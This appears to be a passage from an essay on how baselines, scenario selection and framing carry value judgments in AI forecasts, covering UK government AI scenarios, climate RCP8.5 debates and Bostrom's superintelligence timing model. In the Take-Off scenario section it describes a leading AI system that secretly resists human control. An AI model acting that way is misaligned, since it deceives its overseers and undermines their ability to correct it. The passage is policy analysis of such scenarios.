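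Journalists then choose among the measures again. Semafor's headline, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), mentions two of them. InvestmentNews' headline, *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, mentions only growth, though the article includes a chart of workforce participation. Neither headline mentions that the richest tenth of households might own 80% of the wealth.

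## Do the choice of scenarios and the baseline carry values?

Even a forecaster who could predict every household's income in 2036 would need a baseline to call the result a gain or a loss. A baseline is the course of events against which people measure a change. AI forecasters mostly use one of four: today's conditions, the continuation of a past trend, a world where governments adopt no new policy, or a world without AI.

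Suppose a typical household earns £40,000 today. A forecaster expects it to earn £44,000 in 2036, after inflation, if the government taxes AI companies and shares out the money.

| Baseline | Income in 2036 on that baseline | How £44,000 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Today's conditions | £40,000 | £4,000 more |
| Past growth continues | £46,000 | £2,000 less |
| AI, but no new tax | £43,000 | £1,000 more |
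| No AI | £42,000 | £2,000 more |

All four comparisons are factual claims, and they don't contradict each other. Which one to use often depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what difference AI makes needs the last row, and someone deciding whether to vote for the tax needs the third. People make a value judgment when they choose a baseline because they think households are entitled to it. A politician who says that AI has "cost" families £2,000 is probably assuming that incomes ought to keep rising as they did before.

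Baselines also affect decisions. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people die. The baseline is 600 deaths in the first description and zero in the second.

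### Five futures for British officials

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, gives British officials five futures against which to test their policies. Each combines six uncertainties:

- Capability: how far AI improves and where it overtakes people.
- Distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can afford or download the best systems.
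- Security: whether AI stays under control and how much criminals and hostile states exploit it.
- Adoption: how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone.
- Labour displacement: whether AI mostly replaces workers or helps them.
- Global cooperation: whether countries agree on rules or race each other.

The authors score each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
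|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows in the first two scenarios. In one of them, Open Frontier, cheap downloadable models spread widely and attackers exploit them. In the next two, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Workers keep their jobs and earn more in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy companies replace them and the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

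A high score is welcome for security but not for displacement, where a 5 means that very large numbers of people lose their jobs. Yet in the written description of the Slow Burn chart, provided for readers who can't see it, the scenario is "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement". This wording is probably a slip, but it turns a neutral scale into an evaluation by implying that low displacement is a failing.

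Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so someone had to choose which to use as scenarios. For the original 2023 set, the office took the two extremes of five scales, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the incoherent ones, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Keeping only five was practical, since no official will test a policy against thousands of futures. Which five are "informative" depends partly on what officials are worried about.

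In the current set, only Take-Off scores above 3 for capability, and it scores 1 for security, so officials can't use the set to explore what happens if AI outperforms experts and stays under control. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which made the 2023 set public, included a future that scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The office has since merged it with a similar scenario that scored 1 for safety, because the two overlapped. The reason was editorial, but readers may conclude that very capable AI is bound to be dangerous.

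### What counts as a continuation

The office uses several baselines. Its scales are relative to today, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026. It classifies progress as slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends. It also describes Slow Burn as causing less disruption "than expected", which makes people's expectations another baseline.

The trend is the hardest of these to determine. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete in about half of attempts grew from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, but the office also cites a doubling time of seven months. Tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours, are fewer than four doublings away. AI would reach them in early 2027 at the faster rate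 and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

In the two scenarios where progress "continues", AI completes tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030. Judged by task length alone, that could be a marked slowdown. The paper's explanation is that software is easier to check than most work and that the scenarios don't extrapolate from any single benchmark. This is a judgment about evidence rather than about what is good, but the label "continues" still makes one path look normal and anything faster look like a departure. The AI Futures Project expects its superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas even in the Take-Off scenario AI does not start to overtake experts in general until 2029.

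### Leaving out the British government

None of the five scenarios includes any intervention by the UK government. The reason is that officials want to add a policy to a scenario and see what changes, which is difficult if the scenario already contains it. The scenarios are therefore conditional on government inaction, much as Hanson's forecasts are conditional on a lightly regulated em economy. But the Government Office for Science rejected this condition when it published the first set, calling it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030.

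The scenarios don't follow the rule consistently, though. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" agree on safety standards. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance, and the office's glossary lists the UK as a member, so Britain has presumably agreed to them. Patients also get better healthcare through AI, which in Britain would require the National Health Service to buy it. The most hopeful scenario therefore seems to include some British policy. An official who treats it as a world without intervention will underestimate how much its benefits depend on the government.

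The exclusion also affects which policies the scenarios seem to support. One key finding is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios describe such harm, but none includes an intervention, so they can't show that one would help. A reader who distrusts regulation could fairly ask for a scenario in which a badly designed British law makes things worse. The office does tell officials to look for places where their policies would fail, so it doesn't assume that every intervention works.

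### Five scenarios and no probabilities

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, an approach Betz would probably approve of. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says people can't resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities.

But officials need weights to choose between policies, and if the scenarios come without them, readers will supply their own. Suppose a retraining programme would bring a net benefit of £5 billion in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where many people lose their jobs, and a net loss of £1 billion in the other three. An official who treats all five as equally likely expects a benefit of £1.4 billion. One who gives those two scenarios a combined chance of 10% expects a loss of £0.4 billion. The programme is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in six, and nothing in the scenarios shows whether it is.

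The Department of Health and Social Care has already weighted the scenarios itself. It assumed high capability as its baseline and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It reasoned that the important question for the health service is how to use advanced AI, not whether it will exist. This looks sensible after the progress of 2026, but in effect the department gave no weight to a slowdown.

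The office does make some forecasts. It says in its key findings that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that a few companies are likely to keep dominating the frontier. Even calling a scenario plausible implies that its probability isn't negligible. Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but the office is still judging likelihood.

### New names and a more hopeful scenario

| 2023 name | 2026 name |
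|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off |
| None | Augmented Growth |

The old names made more obvious value judgments. "Disappoint" implies that people hoped for more from AI, but someone who feared for their job might have found the same future a relief. The change from "Wild West" to "Open Frontier" replaces a suggestion of lawlessness with one of opportunity. Some of the contents changed too. The authors say they gave more attention to the opportunities of downloadable models, and that AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. But "Transformation Economy" is a gentle name for a future with recession-level unemployment, in which only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs.

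Augmented Growth is the biggest change. In 2023 the office "deliberately avoided" scenarios that were largely benign or favourable. Most of the experts it consulted thought that AI would need government intervention to go well, and the scenarios contained none. A favourable scenario would also have given officials little to test. Three years later the office added Augmented Growth "to help provide a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". In this scenario most people are better off, although some countries evade the safety standards and many workers' skills decline.

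Balance could mean that the set reflects how likely good and bad outcomes are, but the office can't claim that without probabilities. It could also mean that officials should practise for opportunities as well as dangers. This is a reasonable aim, and the office's earlier public consultation offers some support for it, since participants found risks much easier to imagine than benefits. But the aim rests on a judgment about how bad it would be to miss an opportunity. An official who thinks an unforeseen disaster would be far worse might have kept the old approach and made the fifth scenario about another danger.

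Whether an outcome is an "opportunity" also depends on who benefits. The authors treat profits flowing overseas as a problem, although some American officials might welcome them. They are open about this, and ask users which scenario is "best" for the UK and whether people elsewhere would prefer another. Leaving that choice to officials resembles what Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommended for climate assessments. The authors also acknowledge that their six uncertainties leave out loneliness, inequality and the quality of jobs, and suggest that officials develop these themselves, but officials who don't will plan for the outcomes the authors considered most important.

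The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is blunter about why it chose its scenarios. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, which allow 512 combinations, and aimed for no more than ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers. They left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Even if such models had a 70% chance of causing no large-scale misuse, every scenario that included them would still show it. Each scenario could be accurate, yet the set could make downloadable models look more dangerous than they are. A careful reader can correct for this using the researchers' explanation, which a minister who sees only the scenarios won't have.

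### "Business as usual" in climate research

Climate researchers have argued about similar choices for longer. In 2011 they published four standard paths for greenhouse gases, so different teams could run their models on the same assumptions. The highest, RCP8.5, combined a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual".

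Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature* in 2020. RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, while renewable energy was becoming cheap and many countries had adopted some climate policies. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They also worried that presenting the worst case as the likely one could make people give up, a concern similar to Huang's complaint about AI 2027.

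Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1% of its path, and thought it was still the most useful of the four scenarios for assessing risks up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, and that expected emissions from fossil fuels were well below the path. Other defenders said planners need a severe case whatever its probability. An engineer designing a sea wall, for example, may care more about the worst plausible flood than the most likely one.

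The two sides were partly answering different questions. One was how closely emissions follow RCP8.5, which is a factual matter. The other was how much attention a severe but unlikely future deserves, which depends on how bad it would be to be unprepared. The phrase "business as usual" made this harder to see, because it could mean either a world without climate policy or the continuation of current trends. These became very different as renewables got cheaper and governments began to act. A plan that limits warming to 2°C prevents 3°C of warming if the baseline is 5°C, but only 1°C if the baseline is 3°C.

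Researchers have since changed how they design scenarios. The newer Shared Socioeconomic Pathways separate how societies might develop from how much the climate warms, so modellers can apply different climate policies to the same society. The IPCC normally gives scenarios no likelihoods, but in 2021 it noted that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5's was considered low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate models, judged emissions that high implausible and made their highest-emissions scenario lower. AI forecasters could likewise say "no new policy" or "current trend" when that is what they mean, and revise extreme scenarios when the evidence changes.

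### Counting the deaths that happen anyway

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that many people misjudge the danger of AI because they compare it with a safe world that doesn't exist. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as others have.

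The daily figure adds up to about 62 million deaths a year. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only deaths caused by AI will welcome any delay that makes it safer. But if AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths, someone who also counts those will want a year's delay to reduce extinction risk by at least about three quarters of a percentage point.

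Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If other medical research would let people live 700 years without superintelligence, the threshold falls to 50%. One commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats such research as a side check, though it is the most obvious alternative for saving the same lives. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough would justify waiting much longer.

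Besides "never", the alternatives to "now" include waiting for a limited time. In a second model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, his formula gives a best waiting time of about nine years and four months, by which point the risk is about 19%.

| Option | Life expectancy of people alive today |
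|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 years |
| Launch now | 700 years |
| Wait about nine years, then launch | 910 years |

Launching now therefore gains 660 years compared with never launching but loses 210 years compared with waiting. Quoting only the 97% threshold makes launching now look much better than it does in Bostrom's fuller analysis. He recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully, though he adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

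The most serious objection is that Bostrom's choice of whose lives to count largely settles the answer. He counts only people alive today, and one LessWrong commenter wrote that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". We can test this by adding future generations to the simple model while leaving its forecast for people alive today unchanged. Suppose that, unless humanity dies out, 100 more generations as large as today's population will each live for 73 years, with or without superintelligence. This adds 7,300 years of life for every person now living. Never launching is then worth 7,340 years per person and a successful launch 8,700, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 16%. With 1,000 generations, it falls to about 2%.

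Bostrom acknowledges this limit. The paper's subtitle mentions existing people, and he leaves the wider analysis for later work. He told commenters that this isn't the view he would endorse all things considered, and that it is useful to work out one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people in the distant future. These are good reasons to publish the calculation, but they don't support the heading "Acceptable AI-risk" on the paper's table of thresholds. The table shows when launching would raise life expectancy, which doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

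Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds, and Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. As with Plan A, no calculation of gains and losses can answer this objection. Haggstrom also criticizes Bostrom for studying this question first and leaving the interests of future generations for later. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's research priorities, but it gives no reason to doubt his arithmetic.

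Bostrom's point about the baseline holds despite these objections. People who favour a long delay should count the deaths that would occur in the meantime, even if they conclude that preventing extinction matters more.

### Whether one path has to be the default

Some critics think that AI forecasters and campaigners present one possible future as the only one. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three groups: people who warn of extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. They argue that each group treats AI's future as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies governments consider.

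The charge is partly right. If a government believes nobody can stop AI from spreading through hospitals and police forces, it won't ask whether to allow this. But Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse only one text from each group, and their account of those texts weakens the claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, their example of the first group, expects disaster by default but calls for an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute, their example of the third, thinks communities can reshape AI or reject it. Neither position makes sense if the future is fixed. A forecast of what will happen if nobody changes course is conditional, and people usually make such forecasts because they hope someone will change it.

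Options can be compared without making one of them the default, as in the table of life expectancies, which ranks three courses of action. Defenders of defaults can reply that a minister can't learn what a pause would achieve without a forecast of what would happen if there were no pause, but that forecast can simply be one of the options. People need a default only when they describe the differences as gains and losses, or when they decide who has to justify themselves. If development is the default, those who want a pause have to show that it would do more good than harm, whereas if a pause is the default, the companies have to show that their systems are safe enough to continue. The two sides could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about which of them should have to prove its case.
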